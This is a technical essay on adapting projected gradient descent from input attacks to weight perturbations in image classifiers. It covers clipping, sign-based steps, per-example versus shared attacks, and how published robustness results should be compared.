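# Projected gradient descent on neural network weights: clipping, step size and the comparison of models

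## From perturbing inputs to perturbing weights

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative search for a small change that makes a neural network fail. Researchers know it best as an attack on inputs, where it alters an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network misclassifies it. The same procedure also works on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. It then searches for a small change to the weights that makes the network's answers worse on unaltered inputs. The result measures how much a trained network depends on the exact values of its weights.

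### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on both the image and the network's weights w, so we write the classifier as f(x; w). Even a modest network has millions of weights.

Training uses a loss, L(w, x, y), to measure how wrong the scores are on an image x whose correct class is y. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

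The gradient of the loss is a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each variable increases and the others stay fixed. Because the loss depends on both w and x, it has two gradients. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇w L, and steps against it to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇x L, has one entry per pixel and gives the direction in which to change the image to increase the loss. An attacker can increase the loss by following either gradient. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued from this symmetry that parameters deserve as much scrutiny as inputs.

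An attack also needs a limit, since an unlimited change can ruin anything. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This ball is shaped like a box, because each pixel can vary independently within its own interval, from ε below its original value to ε above.

### The fast gradient sign method

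Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can do so much harm. Suppose a score is purely linear, the sum of n pixel values each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. For an image with 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights of average magnitude 0.01, a shift of 1/255 per value, one level in an ordinary 8-bit image, raises the score by almost 6.

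A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it is close enough. They replaced the loss by its linear approximation at x, for which the best move inside the box is easy to write down:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(w, x, y))

Here "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The fast gradient sign method, as this is called, computes the gradient once and takes a single step to a corner of the box. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The single step is guaranteed to find the worst case for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, but not for deep networks. For a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s, the step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

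### Projected gradient descent on inputs

The loss surface of a deep network bends, so the slopes at x may be wrong by the time the attack reaches the corner. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many short steps instead and computed a fresh gradient at each one:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(w, x(t), y)) )

The search starts at x, or at a random point in the ball, and runs for K steps. The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the nearest point of the ball. For a box, projection is just clipping. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 and climbs at every step reaches 108 after four steps; the fifth takes it to 110, and clipping puts it back at 108. (The loss rises throughout. The name speaks of descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

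The radius ε defines the problem by fixing which changes are allowed, while the step size α and the number of steps K only affect how well the search solves it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it at ε = 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. The network and radius were the same in all three attacks, so the drop of about ten points between the first and the last came from better searching. Accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

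It is harder to say how far the worst case lies below that limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but granted that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. Their experiments perturbed inputs, and the loss may not behave the same way as a function of the weights.

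PGD remains a standard test. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps, each a quarter of the radius, with a random start and three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image. The steps add up to five times the radius, enough to cross the box twice.

### Why anyone perturbs weights

Researchers began studying weight perturbations for different reasons than input attacks, several of them related to hardware. The original motive for studying input attacks was that a human viewer might not notice the altered input, which does not apply to weights because people do not inspect them by eye.

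*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) studies chips that save energy by running their memory below its rated voltage. The rate of bit errors rises exponentially as the voltage falls, and a network that tolerates errors in 1% of its bits would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes help little at that rate, because they can correct only one error per word and 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more.

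Attackers can also cause faults on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and bits there flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card and cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80% with a single flipped bit. They assumed that the card's error correction was off, but a newer attack gets past it on the same card and goes on to take over the host computer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

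Quantisation deliberately changes a network's weights, rounding each to one of a small number of evenly spaced levels to save memory. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) uses a scheme in which the spacing at 8 bits is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. If that largest weight is 0.5, rounding moves no weight by more than about 0.002. At 4 bits, where the divisor is 7, the limit is about 0.036. A fixed limit on how far each weight can move defines an ℓ∞ ball, this time around the weights instead of the input. Engineers who already have the rounded network can measure its accuracy directly, so the worst case over the ball is most useful before they have chosen a rounding scheme.

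Analogue chips are less predictable. They multiply and add using electrical charge or light, which takes a small fraction of the energy a digital chip needs but gives slightly wrong results. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) lists noise, leakage, saturation and crosstalk among the causes, and notes that the errors differ between devices and drift with temperature. Much of this has the same effect as slightly changing the trained weights. Klein found that training with noise was the best protection among the methods compared, provided that the noise in training matched the noise in use. Drift makes that match hard to achieve.

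The remaining reason to perturb weights is to study how sharpness relates to performance on new data. If the loss is a landscape over all possible weights, training is a walk downhill that can end in a broad, flat basin or at the bottom of a narrow ravine. A common hypothesis holds that networks in flat basins do better on new data. One way to measure sharpness is to find how far the loss can rise within a short distance of the trained weights, which is what a weight attack estimates. However, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which sharpness seemed to capture performance on new data only when combined with the size of the weights.

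### Random noise, worst cases and flipped bits

These motives lead to different questions, and an answer to one can be badly misleading about another. A chip designer may want to know the average damage from random noise. Someone who needs a guarantee for every change up to a given size wants to know the worst damage any of those changes can cause. A security engineer facing Rowhammer wants to know the damage from a few flipped bits.

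Sun and colleagues compared the damage from random and worst-case changes to the weights. Let k be the number of weights, G the length of the gradient, and ε (for this calculation only) the length of the whole change. For small ε, the worst change raises the loss by about ε·G. A random change is nearly perpendicular to the gradient when k is large, and its uphill and downhill contributions cancel on average, leaving an average effect of order ε² · tr(H)/k, where tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each weight. The typical first-order effect of a single random draw is about 1/√k of the worst case, or 0.03% with ten million weights. Random trials will therefore practically never find the worst case, however many an experimenter runs, and the worst case poorly predicts the effect of ordinary noise.

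Bit flips break the pattern because they change very few weights by very large amounts. Rakin and colleagues flipped 13 chosen bits out of the 93 million in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and its accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection fell from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1%. In their format, flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 128 levels, slightly more than the largest weight in its layer. In the 16-bit floating-point format that Lin and colleagues attacked, flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.01 into about 655. No box of modest size contains such a change, so Stutz and colleagues built a variant of PGD that instead limits the number of flipped bits, with at most one in any weight.

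Weight PGD, which Tsai and colleagues adapted from the input attack, searches for the worst change to the weights within a region. A network that does well against it tolerates small changes spread over all its weights, but it could still lose most of its accuracy when one exponent bit flips.

### What changes in the move

The formula is almost the same, except that it updates the weights w instead of the input x, but its meaning changes more than its notation does.

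An input attack computes a separate change for each image. A change to the weights affects all images at once, and one that raises the loss on some images may lower it on others. There are therefore two ways to define the worst case. Sun and colleagues look for the single change that most raises the loss over a whole dataset, while the theory of Tsai and colleagues allows a different worst change for each example. The worst-case loss under the per-example definition is always at least as large, and it can overstate the loss of any single perturbed network.

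Unlike weights, pixels have a natural range. Durgule therefore clips each altered image twice, once to the ball and once to the valid pixel values, and Captum's *Robustness*, the documentation of a software library that implements the input attack, describes lower and upper bounds for the same purpose. Ordinary floating-point weights need clipping only to the ball. The pixel range also limits which radii are sensible for images because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey. The nearest equivalent for weights is a box large enough to let every weight reach zero, since a network whose weights are all zero gives the same scores for every image. How large that box must be depends on the network.

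The effect of a given shift also depends on the layer. A shift of 0.01 is 2% of a weight of 0.5, but it is enough to reverse the sign of a weight of 0.005. The theory of Tsai and colleagues lets each layer have its own radius, although their experiments used the same radius for every layer. The region could also scale with each weight. Training is further complicated because the attacker and the trainer both change the weights, whereas an input attacker changes only the pixels.

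Human perception is the hardest part of the input setting to replace when perturbing weights. Goodfellow and colleagues could define a small change by the precision of a pixel, since an image file doesn't record anything finer. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022) proposes that a change to the weights should be numerically small and also leave accuracy on ordinary inputs looking normal, so that the user suspects nothing. The attack in that paper meets this condition and makes the network easier to fool with altered inputs. Weight PGD can't use the condition, because it aims to raise the loss on ordinary inputs. Its radius has to be based on something else, such as the rounding step of a number format or the measured error of a chip. Without such a basis, ε is useful only for comparing one network with another, and the comparison depends on any arbitrary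 choices in how ε is defined.

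## The weight attack step by step

Weight PGD copies the weights of a trained network and changes the copy in small steps that raise the loss, keeping every weight within ε of its trained value. Let W stand for the trained weights, which stay fixed throughout, and V for the copy. In this notation, Tsai and colleagues define the attack as

V(0) = W

V(t+1) = Clip( V(t) + α · sign(∇V L(V(t), x, y)) )

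The image x and its correct class y do not change. Clipping works as it does for pixels, with an interval from W − ε to W + ε for each weight. As a program:

```
V ← a separate copy of W
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at V
    V ← V + α · sign(g)
    V ← min( max(V, W − ε), W + ε )    # always around the original W
return V
```

The clipping line must use the original W, not the V of the previous step. Clipping around the previous V limits only the length of a single step. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that limit would never take effect, and 200 steps could move a weight 10 away from its trained value. The same error can occur when the "copy" of W is only a second name for the same memory, because every update to V then changes W as well. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, avoid the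 problem by storing the change instead of the changed weights. Their change starts at zero, and clipping keeps each of its entries between −ε and ε, which gives the same result as clipping V around the original W.

The formula also needs a rule for a gradient of exactly zero. Tsai and colleagues define the sign of zero as +1, while the sign functions in the Python libraries NumPy and PyTorch return 0. Exact zeros are common in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit is inactive for an image, small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights don't affect the loss for that image. Under the +1 rule, all these weights increase by α at every step until they reach the boundary, which can activate the unit. If the sign of zero is 0, they stay the same unless changes elsewhere activate the unit. The choice matters most when the gradient comes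 from a single image, since most units are active for at least some images in a large set.

An attack may also be limited to part of the network. Zhang and colleagues let the attack change some parameters and hold the rest fixed, so they can test a translation model one layer at a time. Tsai and colleagues attack all four layers of a small MNIST classifier, about 111,000 weights in total, for 100 or 200 steps, but do not report α.

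### An output layer by hand

Suppose that a network has two classes and that the layer before its last turns an image into the activations z = (2, 1). In the last layer, each class has a row of two weights, and its score is the sum of each weight times its matching activation. The correct class has the row (0.3, 0), which gives a score of 0.6. The other class has the row (−0.2, 0.1), which gives a score of −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.9.

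With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss starts at 0.34, which means the correct class has a probability of 0.71. The gradient for the correct row is −(1 − 0.71) · z, or about (−0.58, −0.29), and the gradient for the other row is the same with the signs reversed. The attack therefore lowers both weights in the correct row and raises both in the other. The table shows the attack's steps with α = 0.05.

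| Step | Radius | Correct row | Other row | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | (0.30, 0.00) | (−0.20, 0.10) | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 1 | either | (0.25, −0.05) | (−0.15, 0.15) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 2 | either | (0.20, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.20) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 and later | ε = 0.1 | (0.20, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.20) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | ε = 0.2 | (0.15, −0.15) | (−0.05, 0.25) | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| 4 and later | ε = 0.2 | (0.10, −0.20) | (0.00, 0.30) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

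With ε = 0.1, the third step would take the first weight of the correct row to 0.15. The lowest value allowed is 0.2, so clipping puts it back there, and the other three weights also return to the ends of their intervals. The same happens at every later step, so the margin stays at 0.3 and the network's prediction stays correct however long the attack runs. With ε = 0.2, the third step produces a tie and the fourth changes the predicted label.

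Until clipping takes effect, each step lowers the correct score by α · (2 + 1) and raises the other by the same amount. The margin therefore falls by 2α‖z‖₁ per step, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. No change to these four weights within the box can lower the margin by more than 2ε‖z‖₁, the bound that Tsai and colleagues prove for changes to a final layer. The attack reaches this bound, so it finds the exact worst case. For this image the bound is 6ε, so the label can flip only if ε exceeds 0.15.

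It succeeds here because the activations never change, so the signs of the gradient don't either. If the attack also changes earlier layers, z changes from step to step, and a weight that first increased may later need to decrease. The bound of Tsai and colleagues also becomes looser, because for a change to one earlier layer it multiplies together the norms of the weight matrices that follow that layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which derives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction, calls these bounds "far less precise" than its own. This criticism does not apply to the example, because no matrices follow the final layer.

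### One change for all images or one for each

The formula contains a single image, but robust accuracy is a figure for a whole test set. For inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the training problem in terms of a worst-case perturbation of each instance. For weights, an evaluator has to choose between the two definitions of the worst case mentioned earlier, which as formulas are:

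per-example loss = average over i of [ max over V of L(V, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

shared loss = max over V of [ average over i of L(V, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

In both, V ranges over the box around W. Accuracy can be much lower under a per-example attack than under a shared one. Suppose the attack changes a single weight by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.1, and that one image has a margin of 0.05 + δ and another a margin of 0.05 − δ. A per-example attack uses δ = −0.1 on the first image and δ = 0.1 on the second. Both margins fall to −0.05, so both images are misclassified and accuracy is 0%. A shared attack must use the same δ for both images. The first is misclassified only if δ < −0.05 and the second only if δ > 0.05, so the attack can change only one of the two predictions, and accuracy is 50%.

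The right quantity to measure depends on the application. A faulty chip applies the same faulty weights to every image, so the shared attack describes the worst single chip. A manufacturer who sells many chips, each with its own errors, may want to know which images every chip will classify correctly, and the per-example attack addresses that.

In their theory, Tsai and colleagues define the adversarial risk per example, as the probability that, for a randomly drawn image, some allowed change to the weights produces a wrong answer. They do not say whether their experiments also computed a separate change for each image. They write in the main text that the code is in the supplementary material, but in the checklist that it is available on request.

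Judging by the results, though, the attack almost certainly produced one set of weights for the whole test set and left a network that gave every image the same label. Under attack, the ordinary MNIST network scored 9.74% at radii of 0.008 and 0.01, and 8.92% at 0.02. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 974 are 8s and 892 are 5s, so these are exactly the scores a network would get by labelling every image an 8 or every image a 5. If each image had been attacked separately, there would be no reason for the network to classify all the 5s correctly and nothing else. The ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 experiment likewise levels off at 10%, the share of each class in that test set.

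The measured accuracies therefore appear to be for a weight change shared across examples, whereas the theory covers the harder case of a separate change for each example. A per-example attack on the same networks could have lowered their accuracy further.

These figures also show the lowest accuracy a shared attack tends to reach. A network that gives the same answer for every input still gets that class right, so 10% accuracy on a ten-class problem can mean complete failure. Sun and colleagues report the same minimums for their single-step attack on ResNet-34, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A per-example attack can reach 0%.

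The per-example attack needs much more memory or time. It alters the network separately for each image, so 10,000 images produce 10,000 networks. Even for the small MNIST classifier, storing them all takes 1.1 billion weights. An input attack on the same images uses one set of weights, and graphics cards process the altered images efficiently in batches. Running the weight attack on one image at a time saves memory but loses the speed of batches, and 200 steps per image means two million separate gradient computations.

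A program can also accidentally implement something between the two definitions. Evaluation code usually loops over the test set in batches. If it attacks the original weights separately for each batch and then restores them, each weight change is shared only within a batch. The two images above would give 50% accuracy if they were in the same batch and 0% if they were in different ones. Larger batches generally make such an attack weaker, so the robust accuracy depends on batch size, which most readers would assume was chosen only for convenience.

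### Which images supply the gradient

A shared attack can compute each gradient over all the images it uses or over a fresh batch at every step. Sun and colleagues compute the gradient over an entire dataset, but only once, because their attack has a single step. Zhang and colleagues take many steps and draw a new batch for each, usually making one pass through the data, so the number of steps depends on the size of the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, one pass takes 391 steps over the 50,000 training images and 79 over the 10,000 test images.

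Using batches greatly reduces computation. Two hundred steps with the full MNIST test set require two million image gradients, whereas 200 batches of 128 require 25,600. However, batch gradients are noisy, and this affects the sign step. Suppose a weight's gradient is positive on 60% of the batches and negative on the rest. The weight goes up by α on six steps out of ten and down by α on the other four, so on average it rises by only a fifth of α per step, whereas a full gradient of constant sign would move it by α each time. Each batch also moves the weight by the same amount, however large its gradient. If the minority of batches has much steeper gradients, the weight can therefore drift in the opposite direction to a step based on the full gradient.

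The evaluator can compute the gradient on one set of images and measure accuracy on another. Using the test set for both estimates the worst damage that any allowed change could do on those images. Some of that damage may be specific to them, just as a network can overfit its training data. Computing the gradient on other images and measuring accuracy on the test set captures damage that carries over to new data, and it normally gives a higher accuracy. In the two-image example, an attack that uses only the first image gives δ = −0.1. This raises the margin of the second image to 0.15, so an evaluator who tests on the second image finds no damage.

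Another drawback of taking gradients from training images is that the network already fits them well. An image contributes to the output-layer gradient in proportion to one minus the probability the network assigns to its correct class. Given the same activations, an image whose correct class has probability 0.999 therefore contributes 1/500 as much as one whose correct class has probability 0.5. If this probability is close to 1 for nearly all the training images, a few hard or mislabelled ones may determine the direction in which the weights move.

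Published papers often do not report which part of the dataset supplied the gradients for the attack. Zhang and colleagues, for example, score robustness on test data but leave this out. The omission matters more in one experiment by Tsai and colleagues, who measure how well robustness generalises to new data by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy, both under attack. A single attack built from training images would tend to lower training accuracy more and shrink the gap, while one built from test images would tend to widen it. This effect matters because the gaps are small, all below ten percentage points in their runs with two standard forms of weight penalty.

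### The loss and the starting point

An attack that starts exactly at W can move only if the gradient there is nonzero, which it nearly always is for cross-entropy. Let q be the list of probabilities that the attacked network assigns to the classes, and let y be the list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is q − y, which is zero only if the network is completely certain of the right answer. Training pushes the average gradient over the training set towards zero, but in practice it stops short of an exact minimum, and the size of the sign step doesn't depend on how small the remaining gradient is.

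The value assigned to the sign of zero can change the result of the attack. In the two-image example, the gradients of the two images cancel exactly at δ = 0, where their average loss is lowest. A shared attack that treats the sign of zero as 0 would stay there and leave accuracy at 100%. Under the +1 rule, which treats the sign of zero as +1, it would move to δ = 0.1 and break one image. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but rounding can also produce zero gradients on single images. Once the margin exceeds about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and the gradient for its output row becomes zero. The other rows still have tiny positive gradients and rise by a full α. Under the +1 rule, the correct row rises by the same amount, so changes to the output layer no longer reduce the margin.

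The starting point becomes a serious matter with a different loss. Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, train networks for analogue chips and attack the weights during training. Their attack maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the original network and those of the attacked one. If p lists the original probabilities and q the new ones, this divergence is

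KL(p, q) = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The KL divergence between the network's original output p and its new output q is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The trained weights W therefore minimise the quantity that the attack is meant to increase. The gradient with respect to the new scores is q − p, which is the cross-entropy gradient with the network's original output in place of the correct label. This gradient is zero at W because q = p there. A signed attack starting at W would either leave the weights unchanged or, if the sign of zero is taken as +1, increase every weight for no reason.

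Büchel and colleagues start instead from a random point near W, adding noise to each weight in proportion to its size. They do not explain the random start, but their loss requires it. The noise alone does little harm. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a random change with a radius of 10% of each weight's size lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 91.40% to 90.63%, while their gradient attack with the same radius lowered it to 17.50%.

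An evaluator can use the KL loss on unlabelled images, but the loss increases with any change in the network's output, including an improvement. In the worked example, the output layer has an original margin of 0.9 and ε = 0.1. If the random start lowers the margin slightly, the attack reduces it to 0.3 and the divergence reaches 0.040. If the start raises the margin slightly, the attack increases it to 1.5 and the divergence reaches 0.034. In the second case, the attack makes the network more confident of the right answer, and it does not reverse direction because the KL gradient points away from the original margin on both sides.

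Cross-entropy is a more natural choice than the KL loss for measuring lost accuracy. Büchel and colleagues use it in their main tests under attack because testing with the KL loss would have favoured the networks they had trained against that loss.

A random start is optional with cross-entropy. Its main use is to repeat the search from several points and keep the worst result, as Durgule does for inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared zero and random starts for weights, but only within their training method. On German–English translation with two attack steps per update, the BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) was 35.88 with the zero start and 35.73 with the random start. The trained models were scored without an attack on their weights, so these results do not show which start makes the attack stronger.

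Even cross-entropy is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. Suppose that a shared change δ, again limited to 0.1 in either direction, gives one image a margin of 1 − 50δ and two others margins of 0.05 + δ. At δ = −0.1, the model misclassifies only the two others, and the total loss is 1.44. At δ = 0.1, it misclassifies only the first image, but with a margin of −4, which raises the total loss to 5.26. An attack that maximizes the loss therefore ends at δ = 0.1 with an accuracy of 67%, although δ = −0.1 would have lowered the accuracy to 33%. The first image dominates the gradient from the start because its margin is so sensitive to δ, and once it is misclassified, the attack can still increase the loss by making that margin more negative.

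An evaluator can partly make up for this by measuring accuracy after every step and returning the V with the lowest accuracy instead of the last one. Every V lies inside the box, so any of them is a valid result of the attack. This helps when an attack that draws fresh batches ends on a V with higher accuracy than one it found earlier. It would not help in the three-image case, because there the attack moves away from the better answer at the first step.

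## Why the update uses only the sign of the gradient

If the only limit is on how far each weight may move, and the loss is close to linear over one step, no step raises the loss more than moving every weight as far as allowed in the direction of its gradient's sign. The update therefore doesn't need the size of each gradient entry, which shows how strongly that weight affects the loss.

### The best step under a size limit

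Let g be the gradient at the current weights V, and let u be the change that the attack makes in one step. For a small change,

L(V + u) ≈ L(V) + gᵀu

where gᵀu is the sum of each gradient entry times the matching change. In this approximation a longer step in a good direction always gains more, so the problem needs a limit on the size of u, and the best step depends on how we measure that size.

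Suppose first that no weight may move by more than α, which means ‖u‖∞ ≤ α. A weight with gradient entry gᵢ can add at most α|gᵢ| to the sum, and it does so by moving the full α in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. Moving one weight takes nothing away from the others, so the attack can do this for all of them at once:

u = α · sign(g), with a predicted gain of α‖g‖₁

Now suppose that the limit applies to the ordinary length of the whole change, ‖u‖₂, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Moving one weight further now leaves less for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that gᵀu is at most ‖g‖₂‖u‖₂, with equality only when u points along g, so the best step is

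u = α · g / ‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of α‖g‖₂

Sun and colleagues cover both cases with one formula. For p > 1, the ℓp norm of u is the sum of |uᵢ|^p raised to the power 1/p, and under the limit ‖u‖p ≤ α the best step is

uᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) / C, with a predicted gain of α‖g‖q, where q = p/(p−1)

The constant C is the ℓp norm of the list of values |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and it scales the step to size α. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms. As p grows, the exponent 1/(p−1) shrinks to 0 and |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) tends to 1 for every nonzero gᵢ, so only the sign remains. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the step concentrates on the weight with the largest |gᵢ|. Sun and colleagues use the formula once, with the whole radius in place of α, while Zhang and colleagues use it for every step of their attack.

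For three weights with g = (1.2, −0.5, 0.01) and α = 0.01, the formula gives these steps:

| Limit on the step | Change to the weights | Predicted gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.0100, 0, 0) | 0.0120 |
| ℓ2 | (0.0092, −0.0038, 0.0001) | 0.0130 |
| ℓ3 | (0.0092, −0.0060, 0.0008) | 0.0141 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.0100, −0.0100, 0.0100) | 0.0171 |

The gains cannot be used to rank the four kinds of attack, because at the same α the ℓ∞ limit allows every change that the others allow, and more. The signed step has a Euclidean length of 0.0173. A step of that length along the gradient would gain 0.0225, but it would move the first weight by 0.016, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Clipping each entry to 0.01 reduces the gain to 0.0153, which is less than the signed step achieves.

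The signed step is also still the best step for the linear approximation after clipping, which keeps each weight within ε of its trained value. The step size and the clipping each limit every weight to its own interval, so a signed step followed by clipping moves each weight as far in its best direction as both intervals allow. A step along the raw gradient is generally no longer the best one once clipping changes it.

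A step size α chosen for one norm is of little use in another. A signed step over k weights has ℓ2 length α√k, which is about 333α for the 111,000 weights of the MNIST classifier that Tsai and colleagues attacked. The radius also depends on the norm. When Zhang and colleagues trained a translation model against their attack, the best radius was 0.0006 under ℓ∞ and 0.4 under ℓ2.

### Layers with large and small gradients

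A network's layers can have gradients of very different sizes. Suppose the entries are about 0.01 in one layer and 0.0001 in another, and stay constant during the attack. If updates with the raw gradient move the first layer's weights to the edge of the box in 10 steps, they take 1,000 steps to do the same in the second layer. Updates with only the sign of the gradient take the same number of steps in both layers.

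*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) describes the signed step using a norm that measures the change to each layer by its largest entry, and the change to the network by the largest of those values. The signed step is also the best step when this norm is limited to α, so an attacker would choose it if each layer had its own limit of α.

Differences of this kind are large in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, studied them during fine-tuning and found that layers with large gradients often had high curvature as well. A raw step therefore moves the weights most in the layers where the linear approximation fails soonest. This worsens their bounds on training time much more for raw-gradient methods than for signed ones. The same argument about step sizes applies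 to an attack, even though an attack raises the loss and training lowers it.

Taking the sign also removes the gradient's overall scale, which helps when an evaluator compares models. If one network's gradients are a hundred times smaller than another's, a raw step with the same α moves its weights a hundred times less, and the network may look robust only because the attack barely changed them. The evaluator would have to tune α separately for each network. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this for attacks on images. It searched step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for the raw gradient, while a range from 0.2ε to 2ε was enough for the signed gradient.

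In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning seemed much more robust than conventionally trained ones under an ℓ2 attack that used full gradients, but under a signed ℓ∞ attack the difference never exceeded four percentage points. The paper attributes the smaller difference to the use of the sign, which discards the gradient magnitudes that reinforcement learning had disrupted. However, the two attacks also searched regions of different shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign.

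### Small gradients and noise

Batch noise slows a signed attack most for weights with tiny gradients, which take full steps even when the sign is little better than a guess. If a weight's gradient over the whole dataset is μ and each batch adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 10μ, the batch gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time. Over 100 steps of size α without clipping, the weight advances by 8α on average, with a random spread of about 10α, so its final position depends largely on chance.

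A noisy full step on one weight does little harm to the rest of the attack under a box limit, because each weight has its own allowance. Under an ℓ2 limit, all the weights share one allowance, and 100 such steps would waste much of it.

The missed gain can still be large, because small entries are often numerous. If 1,000 weights have gradient entries of size 0.1 and a million have entries of size 0.001, the large entries contribute 100 to ‖g‖₁ and the small ones contribute 1,000, so a signed step should get ten elevenths of its gain from the small entries. An ℓ2 step should get ten elevenths of its gain from the large entries, because their squares add up to 10 and those of the small entries add up to 1.

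If the small entries are mostly noise, most of that predicted gain disappears. For the weight with noise of 10μ, the batch gradient predicts an average gain of about 8αμ per step, but the average gain on the whole dataset is only 0.08αμ. So α‖g‖₁ computed from a small batch can greatly overstate a step's gain on other images.

Averaging gradients before taking the sign makes the sign more reliable. In this example, the sign of the mean gradient over 100 batches is right 84% of the time instead of 54%. Momentum has a similar effect without extra gradient computations, because it takes the sign of a weighted sum of past gradients. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes momentum as the more stable choice for attacks on images.

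### When a gradient entry is exactly zero

The derivation does not determine the update for a weight whose gradient is zero. Such a weight contributes nothing to gᵀu, so any move between −α and α is equally good, as Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues point out in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025). Most authors leave the weight unchanged. The formula of Sun and colleagues does so in the limit of large p. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) defines the sign of zero as 0, and *Rennala NSGD* (2026), which concerns training, calls this the canonical choice.

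The +1 rule of Tsai and colleagues is just as good under the linear approximation, but it can switch on inactive ReLU units. For example, a unit that receives the activations (2, 1) through the weights (−0.10, −0.05) has an input of −0.25. Raising both weights by ε adds 3ε to this input, which switches the unit on if ε is greater than about 0.083.

Once the unit is active, its gradient is no longer zero and the attack can use it. If the unit favours a wrong class, the attack keeps raising the unit's input. If the unit favours the correct class, the attack lowers the input until the unit switches off, then the +1 rule raises the input again, so the unit hovers around its threshold. The rule therefore lets the attack find units that favour a wrong class but have zero gradient while inactive.

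The upward drift has an especially strong effect in the networks of Tsai and colleagues. These networks have no bias terms, and every layer receives nonnegative inputs, so raising a unit's incoming weights can only raise its total input. The pixel values of an average MNIST digit sum to about 100, so raising all the incoming weights of a first-layer unit by 0.01, one of the radii in their experiments, would raise its total input by about 1.

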